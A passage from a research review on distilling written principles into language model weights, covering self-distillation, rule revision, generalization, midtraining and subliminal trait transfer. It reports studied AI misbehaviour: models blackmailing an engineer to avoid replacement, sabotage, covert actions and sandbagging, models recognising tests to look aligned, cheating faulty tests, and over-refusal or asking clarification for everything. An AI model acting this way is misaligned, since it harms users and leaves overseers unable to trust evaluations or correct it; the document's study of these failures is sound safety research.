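| Olmo-3-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The distilled models were better on the first try but gained much less from further tries, because their answers to the same question tended to succeed or fail together. A developer could easily miss this, because the usual measure of variety, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, was higher for the distilled models on these questions.

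Nicolicioiu and colleagues trace the effect to the policy that training aims for. Let π₀ be the original model, d a correct demonstration, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀. The ideal student is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( (1/(1+β)) · E[ log( π₀(y | x, d) / π₀(y | x) ) ] )

Suppose there are two correct answers and the original model gives one three times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning rewards them equally, so its ideal policy keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. In self-distillation, the common answer turns up more often as the demonstration, and the teacher gives higher probability to answers that resemble its demonstration. If this raises the common answer's log probability by one nat more than the rare one's, and β is zero, the ratio becomes 3e to 1, or about 8 to 1. In a path-finding task, more varied demonstrations didn't solve the problem.

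A fixed page of principles should cause fewer problems. If d is the same for every request and β is zero, the formula reduces to π₀(y | x, d), which is the prompted teacher. A perfectly trained student would therefore give answers exactly as varied as its teacher's. But the teacher's answers may already be less varied than the original model's, as Wen and colleagues found with their safety constitution, and imperfect training with reverse KL can reduce the variety further.

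*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that reverse KL gave unstable results where the teacher spread its probability over several plausible next words. Its remedy adds forward KL at those points. A similar change made Wen and colleagues' student more helpful but removed nearly all of its safety gain, so it may be hard to get both variety and strict compliance.

Some evidence points the other way. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per question and found that the students kept their advantage over the original model throughout. However, they did not compare the students with models trained by reinforcement learning, and they mainly used forward KL.

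### Where a principle applies

A prompt can state when its rules apply, whereas a student has to infer this from examples and can get it wrong. In Snell and colleagues' experiment with numbered tasks, the student relied on the type of input and largely ignored the task number until the researchers mixed the inputs, which cut its accuracy when given the wrong number from 61% to 16%.

Distilling a principle on a narrow set of requests leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose the principle is to present both sides of contested political questions, and every practice request is about a contested election issue. The student could learn the intended rule, or it could learn to present both sides of anything to do with elections. Both rules produce the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. In use, a student that learned the second rule would present two sides when asked what time the polls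 close, but only one side of a dispute over a new motorway.

The remedy is to vary the topic independently of whether the principle is needed, by adding factual questions about elections and contested questions about other topics. This works only if the teacher applies the principle correctly to the new questions. If the teacher applies it too widely, more training examples will teach the student to do the same, as with Llama 2's false refusals.

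Snell and colleagues' results also suggest a way to keep some control. A developer could train the student to follow each set of principles when the prompt contains a short label, so that adding or removing a few tokens turns the behaviour on or off. Judging by their results, the developer would need to train on the same requests under different labels, or the student may ignore the label.

### Changing a rule

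A developer can change a prompted model's behaviour immediately by editing the prompt, but has to train the model again to overwrite a distilled rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gives ease of revision as an advantage of two models that classify messages according to a policy. The developer supplies the policy when the model runs, and can revise it repeatedly without retraining the model.

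Snell and colleagues showed that a second distillation can overwrite the first. They reassigned the numbers, distilled again, and tested the student. Its low score under wrong numbers suggests that little of the old arrangement remained.

Snell and colleagues retrained the student on all four tasks, which was easier than revising a specification, where a developer wants to change one rule and keep everything else the same. When they distilled altered facts, the student also became much less accurate on neighbouring facts that should not have changed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that information stored in weights is difficult to modify or remove without side effects.

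The results for adding new material are more encouraging. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn, and it kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell once training moved on. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for absorbing each new text and penalising it for forgetting earlier ones worked better than fine-tuning on the texts in sequence. But science, tool use and medicine don't contradict one another, whereas a revised rule contradicts the one it replaces. None of these experiments shows that a developer can replace one rule and leave related rules intact.

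It may be safer to keep a copy of the model from before distillation and train that copy on the whole revised text. Ye and colleagues distilled a context in only 50 updates, so retraining a small model this way could take little compute. It takes more if other stages of training follow distillation, because the developer has to repeat those too.

### Reading what a model has learned

Once principles are trained into a model's weights and the prompt is removed, nobody can read them directly, as anyone with access to the prompt could. Asking the model is unreliable because its answer may include a rule it was never trained on. When Claude reproduced a long document about its values, outsiders could not be sure the document had been part of its training until Anthropic confirmed it.

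Distillation could still be easier to inspect than other ways of training a model. In reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, a model learns whatever earns a high score, including ways of cheating, and no text describes what each update taught it. A developer could instead search for short written advice that makes the prompted model more successful, then distil the best of it, so that each update to the weights comes with a text explaining its purpose. The search might also find advice that amounts to cheating, but people could read it and remove it before training.

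The weakness of this argument is that the student may not learn what the teacher's text says. The risk constitution set a definite level of caution, but one student learned to refuse every gamble. In the experiment by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, a model improved at maths after learning from a teacher whose context was a wrong answer to a different problem. Nobody could have predicted that from reading the context. An automated search may also produce thousands of pieces of advice, or lists of rules that work for no stated reason. A developer who reads the advice can catch an openly bad instruction, but would still have to test what the student had learned.

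Researchers have begun to look for weight changes that people can interpret. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an AI system received sixteen worked maths solutions and wrote a small change straight into the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Over four attempts, the edit raised average accuracy on 200 grade-school maths problems from 40.8% to 59.1%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the edited model's prompt made almost no further difference. In some attempts, the edit had nearly the same effect inside the network as that phrase, so a person could describe in plain words what the change did. However, that instruction is only five words long and the model is very small, while Anthropic's constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long.

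## Does the student carry the principles into new situations?

A student can misjudge where a principle applies, as in the example about elections, or learn the wrong principle, like the Gemma student that refused every gamble. Either mistake can always happen, because any set of good answers is consistent with more than one principle.

Suppose a teacher with a page of principles refuses to backdate an invoice, invent an expense or alter a company's accounts, each time because someone would be deceived. A student trained only on the refusals could learn to be honest, to obey accounting rules, or to distrust requests about money. If a manager then asks the student to leave a known brake fault out of a letter to customers, only the first lesson gives it a reason to refuse, because the request breaks no accounting rule and isn't about money.

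Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the problem. Let A and B be two principles and D the training answers. Then

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

If both principles predict the answers equally well, the last fraction is 1 and training doesn't change the odds. A neural network doesn't literally do this calculation, but the formula suggests two remedies. A developer can include something in the answers that only principle A would predict, such as A's reasons, or raise the odds of A in advance, for instance by training the model on text that describes A.

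### Good actions and good reasons

Anthropic tried the first remedy after Claude 4 failed a test called agentic misalignment, in which the model acts through tools such as email. In one scenario, the model learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure mostly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so that in a different setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

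The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas much like those in the test, in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had not chosen the misaligned action. The rate of misaligned actions, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then added a few sentences to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, and deleted those sentences before training. This is context distillation with a filter. The best version of the prompt told the model to admit its uncertainty, work openly within society's rules and oppose deception. It also told the model to argue for changing any rule it thought unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. A student trained on these answers misbehaved 3% of the time.

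| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, answered without the added prompt | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, answered with the added prompt | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant behaved equally well in both 30-million-token datasets, but the answers written with the added prompt spent more effort on the model's ethical obligations. In one, the assistant notes that changing performance data would be falsification, agrees that the metric it is judged by is inadequate, and decides to say so through proper channels. In an answer written without the prompt, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system but mostly analyzes why the rival is dangerous. A student could learn from this answer that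 sabotage is acceptable against a sufficiently bad rival.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that a principle carried over. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why an earlier automated blackout matters, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Nothing in this conversation resembles blackmailing Kyle, yet training on 3 million tokens of such advice improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

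To produce the advice, Claude invented scenarios from sections of the constitution, improved the users' messages, and answered them with an added system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. The student saw neither the added prompt nor the section used for the rewrite. This resembles the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, but with a long document instead of one-sentence principles.

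When the researchers left out the final rewrite, misaligned actions rose to 19%, barely better than no training. The training answers still came from a model with a helpful system prompt, so ordinary context distillation achieved very little with this data, although it had worked well on dilemmas like the test. This may be because decent answers are enough when the training situations match the test, but a student needs much better answers to learn something it can use elsewhere.

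Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. The results fit that conclusion but don't rule out other explanations. The added prompt told the model to be transparent and to defer to humans, which is the behaviour the tests measure, so the student may have benefited more from reading about those particular commitments than from reading reasons. The rewriting step could also have changed the advice as well as the explanation. Deleting the explanations from the rewritten answers and training again would help separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the changed advice.

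The researchers also turned off extended thinking in these datasets. The "reasons" are part of the answer the user reads, whereas deliberative alignment trains the private reasoning trace.

Scores on the original test could also be misleading, so Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like the test had little effect on this broader measure when the data showed good actions alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

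Good behaviour that looks general can depend on small details. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was named "Claude" than when it had another name. Apparently, safety training had tied some of the good behaviour to the Claude character, and the model did not always treat itself as that character.

### The same recipe on Gemini

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind applied a similar method to Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a list of desirable traits in its system prompt, answered difficult requests and then refined its answers. The researchers trained Flash, the student, on these answers with the prompt removed. They then tested it in settings unlike the single-turn advice it was trained on, including five-turn conversations with an auditor that adapted its pressure, conversations with a user whose delusions escalated, and office tasks in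 which breaking a constraint would improve the model's results. The student improved on all four sets of tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant.

The researchers wanted to teach "appropriate agency", so an early version of the training data included examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the student began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" "Always ask" is a simpler rule than "ask when the request is vague", and it predicted the training answers equally well.

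The team then had a model search the datasets for patterns that recurred too often. The model found, for example, that many answers opened by validating the user's emotions. Removing those answers cut such openings from 26% to 20% of the student's replies. The removal made no clear difference to how often the student confirmed a user's delusions, the problem that had made the researchers suspicious of the pattern.

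### Tests that the model recognises

Nearly all this evidence comes from staged situations, and a model may behave well because it recognises the staging. This problem arose in September 2025, when OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini against covert actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes such actions as secretly breaking rules or intentionally underperforming, and treats them as a proxy for scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing its own aims. The models in the 2025 study sometimes noticed that they were being tested, so a lower rate of covert actions does not necessarily mean that they had adopted the principles.

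This effect could be large. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 20% of the time, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. If training only makes the model more suspicious, so that it suspects a test 80% of the time, the measured rate falls by three-quarters, to 2%, even though the model behaves exactly as before with real users.

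Deliberative alignment might be especially prone to this because its student learns to look for the rule that applies to a situation, and a scenario with an obvious chance to cheat is easy to recognise as a test of a rule. Testing on scenarios kept out of training doesn't solve the problem if they look as artificial as the training scenarios.

Researchers have some partial remedies. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, though they could still have recognised it as fiction. One of OpenAI's tests has the model write the next turn in real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, from contexts that tend to produce deceptive replies. This is much closer to ordinary use, but it can only cover situations that have already come up in users' conversations.

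### Which kind of training transfers?

How a developer trains the student may matter as much as the answers it learns from. Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) compared several training methods using one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and one constitution, a shortened version of Anthropic's. The training requests were about violence, aiding crime and invading privacy. The test measured an unrelated behavior, whether the model would object to questions that make no sense.

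One nonsense question is how to reorganise code review once developers accept all of an AI's code suggestions unchanged. It assumes that the acceptance rate, now 64% and rising by 8 points a quarter, will soon reach 100%. A model that has learned a principle such as "don't pretend to know things you don't" should question that forecast. To catch models that object to everything, the researchers rewrote another 50 nonsense questions so that they made sense.

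Only one method improved on the original model. It was essentially the on-policy method of Ye and colleagues, with the constitution in a frozen teacher's prompt. The student trained this way rejected more of the nonsense questions and stayed about as helpful on the sensible ones. Training on replies that the same teacher wrote with the same constitution in its prompt gave no improvement, and neither did reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whole replies against the constitution.

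This result is encouraging because the test is so far from the training data. However, the test used only 50 nonsense questions, so a rejection rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The experiment also lacked a control with an irrelevant text in the teacher's prompt, like the unrelated personality that Dhoot and colleagues used in their experiment on risk. Practice on harmful requests might make a student more willing to challenge any user, whatever principles the teacher had. The sensible questions rule out indiscriminate refusal, but not a milder tendency to challenge users. Baseten also leaves open whether the model acquired anything like a principle.

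Baseten's result is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, since Kutasov and colleagues got wide transfer from off-policy training on fixed transcripts. The difference may come from how the teacher's answers were written. Baseten's teacher wrote its replies in one attempt, and at Anthropic too, answers without the final rewrite taught the student very little. On-policy training may help a student learn more from an ordinary teacher.

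### Does trained character outlast prompted character?

A system prompt can have less effect when a user argues with it or a conversation gets long. If distillation changes the model's default behaviour, the student should keep to that behaviour more reliably in these situations. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open Character Training* with eleven characters, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and one that sabotages its users. Each had a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

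The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered requests with a constitution in its prompt, and the student answered the same requests without the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the student to make the teacher's reply more probable relative to its own. In a second stage, called "introspection", the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those as well.

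To test persistence, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to their real identity. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their characters more reliably, according to a classifier that guessed the character from the reply. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every character correctly. The third row shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than a prompted model's.

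| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after a neutral reply, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after a neutral reply, with introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |

The test of dropping role-play favours the trained model almost by design. A prompted model has one instruction to be sarcastic and a later one to stop acting, so it can reasonably follow the later one. The trained model has no such instruction to drop, and if its usual manner is now sarcastic, answering naturally means answering sarcastically. The result does show that training changed the default, which is the purpose of context distillation. But the saboteur's character persisted in the same way, so whether persistence is good depends on the constitution.

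The students also changed in ways their constitutions don't state. Maiya and colleagues had the models choose between two traits at a time, from a set of about 150, and used a judge to identify each choice from the reply. Models trained on the loving constitution became less inclined to traits that conflict with it, such as arrogance, even though the constitutions only describe desired behaviour. Training on the same constitution also made the three models' trait rankings more alike, raising their average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

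These are mostly changes in style. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all decline, but in different tones. Keeping up a tone through a hostile conversation is probably easier than following a principle when breaking it would achieve the model's goal.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, come closer to testing that. They trained small sets of added weights on advice and stories that Claude had written from its constitution, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks in the data. On small models, these weights worked better than a system prompt summarising the constitution, both against multi-turn attacks and in agentic tests like Anthropic's. The prompt did about as well on short, single-turn attacks, but its protection faded as more text separated it from the harmful request, a distance that doesn't exist for behaviour trained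 into the weights. The added weights also made the models refuse more harmless requests, so some of the gain came from the models being more cautious in general.

### Teaching the principles as text

The second remedy is to change what the model expects before it sees any examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning on good answers. They generate many documents that discuss the specification and train the model to predict them like any other text. This midtraining is not context distillation, because there is no prompted teacher to match. It's closer to the training on a prompt's own text that Askell and colleagues rejected in 2021, except that the model reads many discussions of the principles instead of one short document, and then gets examples of how to act on them.

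Li and colleagues wrote two specifications that recommend the same cheeses for different reasons, one because things should be affordable and the other because of a preference for American culture. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The conversations therefore strengthened a value that extended beyond cheese, and the documents determined which value. In the formula, midtraining changed P(A)/P(B) while the evidence in D stayed the same.

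For a more serious test, the researchers wrote a specification about self-preservation that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. They then tested models in the agentic scenarios where a model learns that it may be replaced. They trained the comparison model on conversations with reasoning traces, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment.

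| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning traces | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to the result of combining them. Midtraining followed by conversations without reasoning traces also beat conversations with traces and no midtraining beforehand. That may be useful to developers who prefer not to train the reasoning directly because they want to read it for signs of trouble.

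The table is limited evidence against deliberative alignment. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's full method includes. It also wasn't trained on the 41 million tokens of documents, so it had learned much less about the specification. The training conversations were unlike the test, but the specification discussed the temptation to resist replacement, which the test involves. The test therefore shows that a model can act on what it has read about a temptation when it meets that temptation, which requires less generalization than handling one the specification never mentions.

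The advantage also depends on how many example conversations the developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less conversation data to get comparable results. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times less when the conversations had no reasoning traces, but only 10 times less when they did. With enough conversations containing reasoning traces, the model without midtraining caught up. Both versions then had misalignment rates near zero, so the test could no longer show a difference. Midtraining may only reduce the number of examples needed, or it may have other benefits that only a harder test would reveal.

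### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues also used midtraining to compare three ways of writing a specification. All three versions contained the same five rules. One had only the rules, another also explained the values behind each rule, and the third broke the rules into many detailed subrules, which were about as long in total as the explanations. Each model received the same amount of training data.

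Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference was in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm, for example by treating a rule about protecting the company as permission to leak an executive's emails. Qwen2.5-32B misused the rules in this way 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero.

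This somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to explain its values in the constitution. It also fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding about reasons, and this experiment controlled for the length of the text. But more detailed rules helped too, and the experiment had only five rules. It also doesn't show what happens when two well-explained values conflict, when explanations might leave a model too much freedom.

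### What Anthropic and Google found with documents

Anthropic trains its own models on documents as well as answers. Kutasov and colleagues generated blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about Claude's constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted the blackmail test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on the texts and stories together cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had not just memorised the text.

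Training on documents taught the models facts about the constitution better than training on question-and-answer chats with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats that present unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, a sign of incomplete learning that persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

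The Google DeepMind team had more difficulty. Midtraining improved results on most of its tests, but only after weeks of work in which it often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but didn't show them in conversation. The team suspects that the training documents need to explain when a trait should not apply, because a model that only sees situations calling for the trait learns to show it all the time.

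### Does the effect last?

OpenAI's experiment from March 2026 is the main negative result. It followed up *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). That paper found that adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs to the training data cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of situation. OpenAI took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on documents about AIs choosing badly, and a third on neither. All three then received training in maths, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training.

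On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as the third copy. On agentic tests, including some of the covert-action scenarios, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AIs in the documents behave well.

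OpenAI's result conflicts with Li and colleagues' findings less directly than it seems to. OpenAI's documents contained stories about choices rather than explanations of a specification, and OpenAI did not follow them with examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues had also found that documents achieve little without such examples. When Kutasov and colleagues followed documents about the constitution with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the benefit survived. Whether midtraining has a lasting effect may therefore depend on the kind of training that follows it.

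Pressure within a conversation is another limit. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues, who midtrained 120-billion-parameter models on documents based on Anthropic's constitution. These models blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control, and they still blackmailed less after chat fine-tuning and further training on maths. At first they were also better at holding their position over two turns of pressure and at resolving conflicts between values, but those advantages disappeared after the chat fine-tuning. Knowing how an AI like Claude behaves by default apparently helped the models less when someone was pushing them to behave differently. There was no comparison with models given the same material during fine-tuning, so the timing may not have mattered.

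### When later examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues reproduced the cheese result in a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, using their own test about an invented shipping business. The model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model midtrained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers instead chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

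The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the assistant chose the cheapest crew even though the charter required a different one. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. When they asked it about the charter, it still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues found this surprising, but the formula helps explain it. Suppose a charter-following model would choose the cheapest crew in 10% of such conflicts and a profit-seeking model would do so in 90%. Each of the replaced examples then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by nine, and ten of them multiply the odds by more than three billion. The other 8,028 examples don't affect the odds. A student that learns from examples should therefore give great weight to the few that distinguish between the two kinds of model. But in a real training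 set those few might be mistakes, such as tasks where cheating happened to earn a reward, and a developer would want the student to follow the specification anyway.

The same experiments tested rules for which the model saw no examples in fine-tuning. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Midtraining on the charter raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two from 19% to 53%, and the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 26% to 37%. Those gains shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. For an invented version of the Python programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on. This is discouraging because a specification contains many provisions that training examples never cover, but most of these experiments were run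 only once and in artificial settings.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. Baines and colleagues used a Gemma 4 model and examples that fitted both motives. They found that midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without reasoning. When they let the model reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

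Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, compare text in the prompt with text in the training data more directly. They gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with faulty tests, so that it could succeed only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learn to cheat often behave worse in unrelated situations too, for example by framing a colleague for misconduct. Earlier researchers had found that using a prompt during training that describes the cheating as acceptable prevents this spread, and it worked here as well.

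Jose and Stastny then tried to train the same idea into the weights beforehand, using about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model endorsed the idea, defended it in debate and applied it to related questions. Yet the documents made misalignment worse. After the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents or a protective prompt.

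In a further experiment, documents linking cheating to particular ethical opinions did make the cheating models adopt those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an existing one, in this case between cheating and being a bad agent. In the cream cheese and invented charter experiments, there were few existing associations to override. A specification that conflicts with what a model learned from billions of pages of human writing may be much harder to instil. None of these experiments distilled the protective prompt by training a student on the prompted model's answers, so it is unknown whether that would have worked where the documents failed.

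## Does the student learn things from the teacher that its answers do not show?

A prompt can affect every token a model writes, even tokens unrelated to the prompt's subject. A teacher with a page of principles in its prompt might word the solution to an equation differently, but too slightly for a reader to notice. A student trained on thousands of such solutions can pick up the difference and some of the attitude behind it, even if a developer checked every solution and found nothing wrong.

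### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as wolves. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
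3. A fresh copy of the same model trains on these replies without the prompt about wolves.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that mention wolves.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on the numbers and in up to 50.4% afterward. This is context distillation with unusual practice requests.

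Cloud and colleagues got the same effect when they fine-tuned the preference into the teacher, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. Students also became misaligned after training on harmless-looking text from a misaligned teacher. But transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student started from different random weights, so the lists probably did not encode the preference in a way that every model could learn.

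Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why a shared start matters. Here is a simplified version for a squared-error loss. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and suppose a little training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + d, where d includes the preference. The student, still at θ₀, takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of inputs. If the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to each weight, the outputs differ by about Jd and the student's step is s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. Then

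s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about, and it points partly towards that change whenever the two models' outputs differ. The guarantee would not hold for a student with different starting weights, because its J would be different. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a single step from the shared starting point.

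Context distillation usually meets this condition, because the teacher is normally the student's own starting model with a prompt added. But the proof applies to a teacher whose weights have changed. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the starting student, so the weight change d is zero and something else must explain the transfer.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" changes a model's activations on average, compared with a neutral prompt:

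v = E[ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

where h stands for the activations and x for a request. Adding v to the activations of a model with no such prompt produced numbers that passed on the preference. Removing v from a prompted teacher eliminated nearly all of the effect. Training gave the student a similar vector of its own, and undoing that change removed more than half of the acquired preference.

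Students did not learn to prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs from the numbers, and adding the vector never made the model name these animals either. Prompts that a single vector describes poorly may therefore be hard to pass on this way. A general attitude, such as suspicion of the user, is probably closer to a constant shift than a conditional rule is, such as asking for a patient's age before giving a dose. If so, a student trained on unrelated answers would be more likely to learn the general attitude of a set of principles than its specific rules.

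### How much of this happens in ordinary training?

A preference does not transfer reliably through lists of numbers. Nief and colleagues' student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when tested without the default system prompt used in training. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer from full fine-tuning in three models.

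Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer from full fine-tuning, in a model with only 160 million parameters. They also tested more thoroughly whether teacher and student need a shared start. When the two were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of less than one point. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one.

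A student picks up more of its teacher's behaviour from more ordinary text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made Llama-3.1-8B misaligned by training it on harmful answers about medicine or sport. The resulting models served as teachers and answered harmless requests, and another model filtered out any answer that still looked harmful. A fresh copy of Llama, the student, trained on the rest. The table gives the student's average rate of misaligned answers on test questions. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

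| How the student learned | Varied harmless requests | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on those answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy, with the teacher scoring the student's answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The on-policy student never trained on text the teacher wrote. Removing misaligned replies from the student's own output before each update discarded 15–20% of the replies, but the student became just as misaligned. Filtering the text can't stop this kind of transfer, because the student learns the misalignment from the teacher's scores. However, these teachers had been fine-tuned rather than prompted, and harmful fine-tuning may leave stronger traces than a page of principles would.

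The transfer can also be beneficial. When Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train misaligned students on requests unrelated to safety, the students' misalignment fell close to its original level. A teacher with good principles might therefore pass on more of them than its answers show.

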